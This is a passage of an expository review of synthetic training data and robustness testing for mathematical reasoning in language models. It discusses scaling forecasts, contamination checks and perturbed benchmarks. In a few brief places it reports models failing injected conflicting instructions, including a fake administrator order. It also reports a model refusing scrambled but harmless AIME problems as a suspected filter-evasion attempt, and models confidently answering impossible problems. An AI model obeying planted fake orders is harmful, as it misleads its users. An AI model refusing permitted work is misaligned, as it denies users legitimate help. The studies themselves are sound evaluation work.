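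Setlur and colleagues also got more out of the same problems by having the fine-tuned model solve them itself, then training it on up to four of its own correct solutions to each. The model did as well as it would have with twice as many problems from the stronger models. Like Chandra and colleagues, they suggest that a model learns more easily from text similar to its own.

But a solution can reach the correct answer despite a bad step, like the one in the last section that counted the same three course choices three times. A model trained on many such solutions learns the bad steps too. When Setlur and colleagues kept the problems fixed and added more solutions the model had generated with correct answers, the scores sometimes stopped improving or fell.

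Training on wrong attempts as well as correct ones was a good remedy. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make one solution more likely relative to another. Their first version compared complete correct solutions with complete wrong ones, and adding more problems hardly helped. A wrong solution usually contains good steps, and this method discourages those too. In the example of the four courses, the attempt that ended in 15 went wrong only in the counting.

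The improved version looks for the step where a failed attempt goes wrong. The model writes several continuations from each point in the attempt, and a program checks how many reach the right answer. To discourage the first step after which the continuations generally fail, the method cuts the attempt off there and compares it with a correct solution. With this change, the model did as well as it would have with eight times as many synthetic problems and correct solutions.

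Under the power laws above, an eightfold saving in data is equivalent to training on eight times as much, which would reduce the error by 27% on GSM8K (8^−0.15 ≈ 0.73) and by only 10% on MATH (8^−0.05 ≈ 0.90). An error of 60% on MATH would drop to 54%, a gain of six points.

### SynthLLM and its forecasts

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how far such gains could go. Their system, SynthLLM, starts from web pages instead of existing problems. A classifier selected about 520,000 mathematical documents from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational pages, and a language model used three methods to write questions from them.

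In the first and simplest method, the model copies any questions already on the page and adds a few similar ones. In the second, the model lists the concepts on the page, combines some of them at random, and writes a question about the combination. In the third, a random walk selects concepts from different pages, as in MathScale. A program then finds the two documents that best match these concepts, and the model uses both to write a question. For example, a page about loans and another about radioactive decay might lead to a question about a debt that halves every six years. A second model answers all the questions, and nobody checks its answers.

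This produced 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on samples of increasing size and fitted the results to a formula called the rectified scaling law:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

- L(D) is the error on MATH after training on D tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited data of this kind.
- D_l, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model already knew before this training. With no new data, the error is B/D_l + E.
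- β determines how quickly the error falls as D grows.
- B sets the size of the part of the error that training can remove.

If E is 15% and B/D_l is 50%, the model starts with an error of 65%. When D^β equals D_l, the removable part has halved and the error is 40%. When D^β reaches three times D_l, that part has halved again and the error is 27.5%. For the 1B model, β was 0.34, so doubling the data multiplied D^β by only 1.27. The 3B and 8B models shared a higher β.

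The D_l term matters because these models had learned some mathematics in pretraining. At first, new data adds little to what a model already knows, so the curve starts flatter than a simple power law. Qin and colleagues tried a power law without this term on the 3B model, and it fitted badly.

The formula also passed a small test. Fitted to the smaller samples, it accurately predicted the 3B and 8B models' scores on the full dataset, about twice the size. The researchers then used it to forecast scores for much larger datasets:

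| Training tokens | 3B model on MATH | 8B model on MATH | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | 60.0% | 71.3% | measured |
| 10 billion | 64.6% | 73.2% | forecast |
| 50 billion | 74.7% | 78.6% | forecast |
| 300 billion | 80.9% | 81.6% | forecast |
| 1 trillion | 83.1% | 82.6% | forecast |
| 4 trillion | 84.4% | 83.2% | forecast |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the gains start to diminish at around 300 billion tokens. This is a forecast for a dataset 67 times larger than the one they had, and the last row of the table is for one about 900 times larger. The forecast also has the 3B model overtaking the 8B model by 1 trillion tokens, although the 8B model was 11 points ahead at the last measurement. It is hard to see why that would happen. The data probably don't determine E very precisely, since scores were still rising at the last measurement, and a small change in the fit there can move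 the forecasts for the largest datasets by several points.

The forecasts also assume that new questions would be as useful as the existing ones. At about 600 tokens per example, 300 billion tokens is roughly 500 million examples, or about 950 questions for each of the 520,000 documents. The real dataset had only a few questions per document from each method. In a separate test with 2,000 documents, Qin and colleagues generated up to 150 questions per document, and scores were still improving. But when they expanded about 6,500 questions from the same documents by rephrasing them or writing versions for different imaginary people, the gains levelled off within the 300,000 examples they tried.

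### Quantity against quality

Removing mistakes from a dataset can lower test scores. GPT-4 solved only about half of the MATH problems at the time, so up to half of the Skywork examples may contain errors. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues trained a verifier to filter them and got a set of a million examples that were about 80% correct. Mistral-7B scored 43.0% on MATH after training on this set, compared with 44.6% after training on a million random examples. The filtered set was less challenging because the verifier had mostly passed easier problems.

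Choosing 360,000 harder problems from the filtered set worked better than choosing at random. LLaMA-2 7B's score rose from 29.4% to 36.7%, but the other two models gained less than a point.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *More Data or Better Data?*, compared many public and home-made datasets. They first trained a small model on a large dataset that they knew worked well. They then trained it again with a new dataset making up 20% of the mix, and measured the change. These are some of the results for MATH:

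| Added dataset | What it contains | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| IndustryCorpus2, maths part | Filtered web pages | −3.7 |
| Retrieved problems | 75,000 existing problems similar to ones the model failed | −1.7 |
| s1K | A small set of carefully chosen problems with long solutions | −0.7 |
| LIMO | Another small, carefully chosen set | −0.3 |
| Math-Cosmo | Textbook material rewritten and explained by a model | +1.7 |
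| Retrieved problems, augmented | Includes new problems that a model based on the retrieved ones | +3.7 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 problems with solutions from a reasoning model | +9.0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. Their results partly support this, since the web pages lowered the score and distillation from a strong model raised it. But the most successful dataset was also about two hundred times larger than s1K or LIMO, which have around a thousand examples each. Good data seems much more useful when there is a lot of it. The comparison also isn't exact, because the scores without the added data ranged from 40% to 55%, and there were no significance tests.

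LIMO (short for "less is more") and s1K had become well known as evidence that a few excellent examples are enough. Zhao and colleagues' results count against this, though a thousand examples can easily have little effect when mixed into a large dataset.

*Bidirectional Curriculum Generation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) got much more from a small dataset by adapting it to the model. It began with 200 problems from GSM8K and MATH. When the model fails a problem, other models write an easier version and a reversed version for it to train on. For example, a model that can't work out what James pays for his beef might first practise finding the beef's total weight. When the model solves a problem, the other models write a harder version and a version from another area of mathematics to test it in the next round.

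After four rounds and only 5,873 training examples, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 60.0% on six benchmarks, up from 44.5%. The best of the other open datasets in the comparison reached 55.8%. However, the base model must have learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining to score 44.5% on tests that include AIME. Hu and colleagues show that a few thousand examples can improve such a model, but not that it could have learned the mathematics from so few.

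### Same size, more variety

Keeping a dataset the same size makes it easier to separate the effect of variety from that of volume. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, built seven synthetic versions of the GSM8K training set, each with roughly 7,000 problems. The least varied version had about seven of the original GSM8K problems with 999 rewrites of each, while the most varied had a tenth of the originals with nine rewrites of each.

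The researchers measured diversity by comparing each version of the dataset with a synthetic reference set based on all the original problems. In a varied dataset, each problem can be paired with a different reference problem that is fairly similar. If most of the problems are variations on the same few, many of the pairs will match poorly. The more diverse the dataset, the higher a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored on GSM8K after training on it, with a correlation of 0.97. How closely the individual problems resembled the reference set made no clear difference.

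With just seven datasets, anything else that increased with the number of originals would correlate with the score too. But volume hardly changed, so it can't easily explain the result. The model also scored higher after training on the reference set than on the original GSM8K problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this to greater diversity, but the solutions came from GPT-5.2, and small models often learn more easily from generated solutions.

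Adding more solutions to the same problems has a similar limit. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, had a teacher model write between 1 and 32 correct solutions to each of 1,833 mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark. Going from 16 to 32 solutions per question still raised the student models' scores by 2 to 3 points with the stronger of two teachers, but by less than a point with the weaker one.

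They explain this by noting that each new solution has a chance of containing something the student hasn't seen. If a tenth of the teacher's solutions use a certain trick, there is a 3% chance that it is missing from all 32 (0.9^32). If one in a hundred uses it, the chance is 72% (0.99^32). Common tricks therefore turn up sooner than rare ones. This leads to a formula for the student's score with r solutions per question, P(r) ≈ P∞ − A·r^−α. P∞ is the highest score the student can reach with those questions and that teacher, A is how far below this the student starts, and α is how quickly it catches up. When fitted to the scores for up to 16 solutions, the formula predicted the scores for 32 well.

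Guo and colleagues also compared datasets with the same number of examples but different mixes of questions and solutions, such as one solution to every question or four solutions to a quarter of them. In mathematics, the mix made little difference for small datasets, but using more questions worked better for larger ones. Once they had used all the real questions, they had DeepSeek-V3.1 write new ones based on the old, but these worked no better than extra solutions to the old questions.

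This seems to conflict with MetaMath, where backward problems helped more than new solutions did, so the kind of new problem probably matters. In programming, *X-Coder* (2026) found that training on 64,000 tasks with one solution each worked better than 16,000 with four each, which worked better than 8,000 with eight each. All of those tasks were synthetic, so generated problems can evidently add variety.

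Getting that variety becomes harder as a dataset grows. *Invent a Dataset* (2026) tested five leading models on generating up to 20,000 prompts without any starting examples. Between 6.2% and 19.2% of the prompts were exact duplicates, and the share rose with dataset size. A system designed for the task produced no exact duplicates, so they are avoidable, but anyone who simply asks a model for more problems will get fewer distinct problems than the total number generated.

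### When the test resembles the training data

Almost all of these curves come from tests that closely resemble the training data. Li and colleagues generated their problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, then tested the models on the matching test sets. Higher scores on those tests could come from learning a general method or from familiarity with similar problems.

Their results on a Hungarian school exam suggest that the resemblance matters a lot. LLaMA-2 70B scored 22% on the exam after training on 480,000 problems in the style of GSM8K. It scored 59% after training on the same number in the style of MATH, and 65% with an equal mix of the two. The exam has only 33 problems, so the difference between 59% and 65% may be chance, but the gap between 22% and 59% is too large to be chance.

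Qin and colleagues compared SynthLLM with OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of 14 million examples based on GSM8K and MATH. An 8B model trained on 3.2 million SynthLLM examples scored slightly lower on those two benchmarks than one trained on OpenMathInstruct-2 (66.1% against 67.5% on MATH). It scored higher on the other four tests, including college mathematics (44.3% against 39.2%).

*Skywork-Math* reports a check for contamination. The researchers had already removed problems that shared a run of 30 words with a MATH test problem. When they lowered the limit to ten words, they removed another 60,000 of the 2.16 million examples, and the three models' scores on MATH fell by 8 to 12 points.

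Zeng, Zhong and colleagues argue that the stricter filter mostly removed unrelated problems that shared stock phrases with the test, such as "Let x and y be nonzero real numbers such that". When they trained LLaMA-2 7B on those 60,000 problems alone, it scored 10.8% on MATH, lower than the 15.2% it got from 60,000 random ones, so the removed problems were probably not copies of the test. Still, they included types of problem on the test that the rest of the dataset apparently didn't cover well. Without them, LLaMA-2 7B scored 37.5%, lower than the 40.5% it scored with a random 1.5 million examples, even though that random sample left out over 600,000 problems.

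## Do the gains survive new numbers, new wording and new formats?

The *Skywork-Math* team searched its own training set for test problems, but outsiders can't search a secret one, so they have to look for signs of contamination in a model's answers. They can write new problems similar to those in the test, or change the test problems in a controlled way. If the model has partly memorised the original test, it should score lower on the new or altered problems.

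These tests also measure the robustness gap, since an unfamiliar wording can confuse a model that never saw the original problem.

### New problems of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from any language model. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 when he sells them, so he has to sell at $44 a share.

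The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues asked the GSM1k writers for the same mix of shorter and longer problems as in GSM8K, and also matched the size of the answers. Other people then solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier.

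Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did better on GSM8K. The Xwin family, which includes the Xwin-Math models from the last section, showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that their training data included some of those problems. The strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, scored about the same on both tests.

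Even the models with the clearest signs of contamination could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k. Contamination on this scale couldn't explain most of the gains in the last section, such as LLaMA-2 7B's 33-point gain on GSM8K from more synthetic problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns the method even if the test is in its training data. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without the pattern, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

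### New names and numbers

Writing problems by hand is slow, and the new ones can leak into training data too. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, much as developers do to make training data. In one problem, a phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes, then $0.50 a minute, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × $0.60 + 50 × $0.50 = $31. The template replaces the prices and times with variables. A new version might charge $0.80 a minute for the first 15 minutes, then $0.60 a minute, so a 40-minute call would cost $12 + $15 = $27. A model that has only memorized the answer 31 will get this wrong.

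The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. In a separate test called GSM-NoOp, they also added a remark that makes no difference to the answer. Some of the results:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
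| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it far more than either. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem first generally didn't help.

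Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. As *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes, people still cite the paper often, although it tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

The falls in the middle column are small for a test with 100 original problems. A model that would get 85% of all such problems right could easily score from 78% to 92% on a particular hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their significance test. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that several of Mirzadeh and colleagues' results were not statistically significant.

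Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models took the same test. If the 100 original problems happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would score lower on the new versions for that reason alone.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also highlighted how much each model's score varied between the 50 versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and the standard deviation was 3.0 points. But random variation alone would give a standard deviation of about 4 points for a model with a 79% chance of getting each problem right.

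In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a student who understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called, so changing the names should cause almost no variation in results. Gemma 2 9B sometimes solved the original problem but failed a version with only the names changed. This inconsistency is a real weakness, but an inconsistent model may still be reasoning.

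*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a 2026 re-analysis, retested 20 open models and allowed for some problems being harder than others. It concludes that the drops are often statistically weak and partly due to dataset biases, though it also identifies some specific ways models fail.

GSM-Symbolic has more three-digit answers than GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues think this hardly matters, because the models are nearly perfect at sums of this size. In its written solutions, Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of the calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But at those rates, the chance of getting four calculations all right is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic (0.989^4 and 0.983^4), so arithmetic could explain about two of the eight points that Gemma lost.

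Whether the added remarks are really irrelevant is also open to dispute. One problem gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. Other failures are harder to excuse. One problem mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off today's prices when calculating what Liam should pay now.

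*GSM-Symbolic* also includes a small experiment with synthetic training data. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 generated problems, each with an extra clause that made it harder. The model improved slightly on other problems with one extra clause but got worse on problems with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that more training data won't improve reasoning, but one small model and 50 templates are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

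### Small changes that require a new method

A model can pass a renumbering test by applying a memorised method without checking that it fits. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore changed problems from the hardest level of MATH in two ways. Suppose the original problem asks for the last digit of 7^100. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1. A simple change would be to ask about 7^102, which ends in 9 by the same argument. A hard change would be to ask for the first digit of 7^100. Only one word is different, but the cycle no longer helps and the solution needs logarithms (the answer is 3).

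A model that recognises the problem and repeats the usual solution will pass the simple version and fail the hard one. But a lower score on the hard versions doesn't prove that the model did this. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out that the hard changes also make the problems more complex to solve, so a model may fail them because it can't do the mathematics.

Nezhurina and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a very easy problem (*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, 2026). Alice has a given number of brothers and sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is his sister too.

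Many models with high benchmark scores almost never solved this problem, and often gave confident explanations for their wrong answers. Others reliably solved some versions but failed versions that differed only in details such as the numbers. The researchers also tested the models on similar control problems, which ruled out trouble reading the sentences or numbers as the cause of the failures. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better, but their success still varied a lot between versions.

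This is stronger evidence of a robustness gap than most of the score drops on GSM-Symbolic, because all the versions are equally easy and the differences were large. But the study covers very little mathematics, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested.

### Newer models on the same problems

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic and the corresponding originals. Its accuracy fell only from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. It solved the original but failed the variant in 18 cases, and solved the variant but failed the original in five.

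Kutakh also had Haiku 4.5 write Python programs instead of reasoning in words. This removes arithmetic errors, but accuracy still fell, from 97.2% to 95.5%. The model probably makes few arithmetic mistakes on school problems, and a program can't correct a misreading of the question.

One of the problems whose variants the programs often failed is ambiguous. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as many corns. He buys 60 more cannolis "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". If this means the 60 cannolis he just bought, he buys 20 corns and ends up with 200 items. If it means the 100 he now has, he buys 60 corns and ends up with 240. Haiku 4.5 nearly always solved the original, but its programs failed on nine of the 11 variants. It may have remembered the intended reading of the original, or the new numbers may have made another reading seem more natural. This problem accounts for up to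 nine of the 31 cases in which the programs solved the original and failed the variant.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026), Golsefid tried a wider range of changes on the same 100 problems. A language model rewrote each problem in several ways and to different degrees, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the results, leaving 4,473. The table shows how often four models from 2024 and 2025 answered correctly. Except in the first row, heavily changed problems count for more than lightly changed ones.

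| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| New wording | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Spelling mistakes and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| New layout | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Long, unnecessary background | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

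New wording had little effect on any of the models. Irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini, whereas o1-preview had lost almost 19 points on GSM-NoOp two years earlier. The tests may explain part of the difference, because Mirzadeh and colleagues chose sentences for GSM-NoOp that seemed relevant. The weaker models struggled with very different changes. GPT-4o mini lost over 20 points when there was more to read, and Phi-4-mini lost about the same when the text was full of mistakes.

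All four models did worse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake order from an administrator. The models were supposed to ignore these and solve the original problem. This is a useful test of whether someone can mislead a model, but a weaker test of mathematical reasoning, because a user who adds an instruction to a problem usually wants the model to follow it.

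Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable. The models noticed when essential information was missing 92% to 95% of the time. They did much worse when the information was impossible, such as 25 children in a class of 20 wearing glasses. Three of the four models objected to only 7% or 8% of these problems and calculated an answer to the rest. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this, though the same models still noticed missing information.

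### Scrambled competition problems

The strongest models now solve school problems so easily that a small change to a problem can have little visible effect on their scores. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) instead used the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and altered their text in 13 ways. None of the changes affected the mathematics, and a program could reverse every one.

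Some changes were mild, such as writing "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others mixed two problems line by line, word by word or letter by letter, and the model had to solve only one of them. Others rearranged the text in a grid. For example, "HOW MANY CLIPS" might become "HOW.MAN" above "SPILC.Y", with the second row running from right to left. In every version except "not not", the prompt included the rule and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it.

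Averaged over the 13 changes, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Accuracy fell far more for two smaller models with public parameters, by 53% for NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around them.

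All the models did fairly well when the vocabulary changed. The open models had the most trouble with rearranged letters, probably because scrambling breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and Qwen3 scored 16%. When the text ran up and down the columns instead, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen3 about 1%.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning depends too heavily on standard text formats. This is plausible, but a model must unscramble the problem before solving it, and a single unscrambling mistake can ruin the solution. AIME answers show only whether the whole task succeeded, so a model that reasons well but unscrambles badly gets the same low score as one that can't do the mathematics.

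The limit on answer length also matters. Each model could write at most 32,000 tokens, and an answer that reached the limit counted as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems, so it probably hit the limit on many attempts. The limit can't explain every failure, because Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the up-and-down grids it nearly always failed.

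To remove the unscrambling, the researchers also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last answer. This time, the models could write up to 128,000 tokens. All five open models were less accurate on the last problem when other problems came before it, while the commercial models held up better. While working on the last problem, the open models gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention (a measure of how much each earlier token influences the next one) to the earlier problems. The researchers think this distracts the models, though they didn't test whether reducing it would improve the answers.

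The open models' lower scores could be due to their training data or their size. Developers often train such models by distillation, and one of the five, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, is a distilled model that scored 0% on some of the letter-scrambling tasks. But the open models are probably also much smaller than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose sizes and training data are secret. A fair test of training data would train copies of one base model on different datasets and give them all the same scrambled problems.

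Less artificial changes can also cause failures in strong models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes an olympiad problem that GPT-5.2 always solved in its original form but only 60% of the time after rephrasing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another problem fell from 60% to 30% when the problem contained typing errors. The researchers selected these cases to show that such failures exist, so we can't use them to estimate how common the failures are. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts at each version. With so few attempts, a fall from six successes to three could easily be chance.

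### What if a model trains on the test?

Keeping the test problems out of the training data is the usual protection against contamination. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked how much difference this makes in reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another copy directly on its test problems, then gave both copies the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is the difference between their scores, as a share of the second copy's score:

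OPG = (score after training on the test − score after normal training) / score after training on the test

A large gap means that seeing the test problems helped a lot. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including one benchmark from outside mathematics:

| Benchmark | Before training | RL on training problems | RL on test problems | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% |
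| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.1% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.7% |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.5% |

With reinforcement learning, training on the test set gave almost no advantage over training on the training set. The model scored 73.6% on MATH after training on a tenth of the training problems, so more data didn't help much either. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with a Llama model and another reinforcement learning method. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap on MATH was large. The model scored 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training problems and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test set.

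Chen and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's training and test problems are now too similar for the test to measure generalisation. Another explanation is that models hardly memorise anything in this kind of reinforcement learning, since they never see a worked solution. A model that had memorised the MATH test would score close to 100%, but the model trained on it scored 74%. Training on the test clearly doesn't set an upper limit on performance here, although Chen and colleagues treat it as one.

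On either explanation, a good score on unseen problems from the same benchmark doesn't show how far the improvement extends. Chen and colleagues therefore ran several stress tests. In one, they trained models on separate difficulty levels. The first version of their paper (2025) reports that the 7B models averaged between 78.6% and 80.1% over all levels, but scored between 52% and 64% on the hardest level. The model that scored 64% had trained on those same hard problems, which helps explain its lead.

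In another test, the researchers used software to arrange about 45,000 problems by similarity of meaning. They trained the models on 2,000 problems from one small region and tested them on five groups at increasing distances from it. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the nearest group, then 6.5, 5 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3B model followed the same pattern, from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and could be chance. But the steady decline in both models suggests that the benefit of narrow training fades as problems become less similar to the training problems.

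Scores fell most when Chen and colleagues changed the mathematical rules in the problems. For example, addition might come before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. After reinforcement learning on MATH, the 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on problems with altered rules, while the 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one case, a model used the normal order of operations instead of the new one.

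Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems, and some may have been faulty. Three PhD students checked a sample of 50 and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so faulty problems probably explain only a small part of the fall. Following an unfamiliar rule is also harder than solving a familiar problem with new numbers, so the fall isn't purely a robustness gap. Chen and colleagues report these scores only for models after reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the training made them more rigid or they already ignored the new rules.

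## Does training on more arithmetic examples teach a model to calculate?

Arithmetic is the simplest test of synthetic data because its rules fit on a page of a school textbook. If a model can learn a rule from examples alone, it should be able to learn these.

### MathGLM's 50 million records

*GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) claims that a 2-billion-parameter version of MathGLM can do multi-digit arithmetic with almost 100% accuracy after training on 50 million generated calculations.

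This is true of addition and subtraction, where the model got at least 98.9% right for numbers of up to five digits. It did worse at multiplication, though far better than the GPT-4 of 2023:

| Digits | GPT-4 | MathGLM, 10 million parameters | MathGLM, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 85.8% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 30.3% | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 79.7% | 94.9% |
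| 5 | 0% | 41.6% | 89.9% |

On a broader test of mixed calculations, the larger model scored 93%. The records worked through long calculations one operation at a time, as in 7×6×4 = 42×4 = 168. Without these intermediate steps, the model scored only 41%. But the records didn't break down individual operations. They went straight from 9978×1335 to 13320630, so they never showed the method for multiplying two long numbers.

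Marcus based his objection on another of the paper's tests, in which accuracy fell from 85% with 5-digit numbers to 41% with 12-digit ones. He writes that a 70% success rate is great for free throws in basketball but terrible for multiplication. He treats the test's results as multiplication scores, although the test mixed several operations. The mistake hardly affects his argument, since a pocket calculator would score 100% on multiplication or on the mixed problems.

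A model could know the method and still show this decline. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers by hand takes 144 single-digit products, compared with 25 for two 5-digit numbers. If a model knew the method but made errors at a constant rate per product, its accuracy would fall from 85% to about 40% (0.85^(144/25)), close to what Yang and colleagues found. They had also added 50,000 records with numbers of 5 to 12 digits to the training data, so the model had already seen numbers of these lengths. A clearer test uses numbers longer than any in the training data.

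### Reversed digits and written steps

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran this test on addition. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, with about 10.6 million parameters. They first looked for the best way to teach it sums of up to three digits.

The usual way of writing numbers makes addition harder for a model that writes from left to right. For example, 132 + 367 = 499, but 138 + 367 = 505. Changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer, so the model has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. If it writes the answer backwards, it needs only two digits and a carry at each step, as in the method taught in school.

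With the digits of each answer in the normal order, the model's accuracy levelled off at just over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With the digits reversed, it went from failing to adding perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Adding a scratchpad, a written record of the intermediate steps, reduced the number of examples needed to 2,000 with brief steps or 1,000 with detailed ones. But each detailed example took 281 tokens, compared with 15 for a reversed sum, so reversing the answers required the least text overall.

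Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on 1,000 examples in each format:

| Format of the 1,000 examples | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34% | 85% |
| Reversed answer | 81% | 66% |
| Brief steps | 89% | 15% |
| Detailed steps | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The number of examples was the same throughout, so the differences come from the format. Reversing the answers made subtraction worse, perhaps because GPT-3 had to unlearn the normal order from its pretraining.

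The small model had learned more than a list of sums. When the researchers removed 500 of the thousand or so possible numbers from the training data, the model trained on reversed answers still added those numbers almost perfectly. But it couldn't add numbers of lengths it hadn't seen in training. After training on reversed sums with one-digit and three-digit numbers, it failed on both two-digit and four-digit sums. Another model, trained on sums in the normal order with up to seven digits, failed on eight-digit sums.

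Training on detailed steps didn't teach models to add numbers longer than those they had trained on. Asked for 8465 + 3541, a model trained on up to three digits miscopied the numbers as 846 and 351, then correctly added those to get 1197. Lee and colleagues conclude that their models had learned a mapping that works only for the trained lengths, which is more than memorisation but less than an understanding of arithmetic.

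### Position encodings and a few long examples

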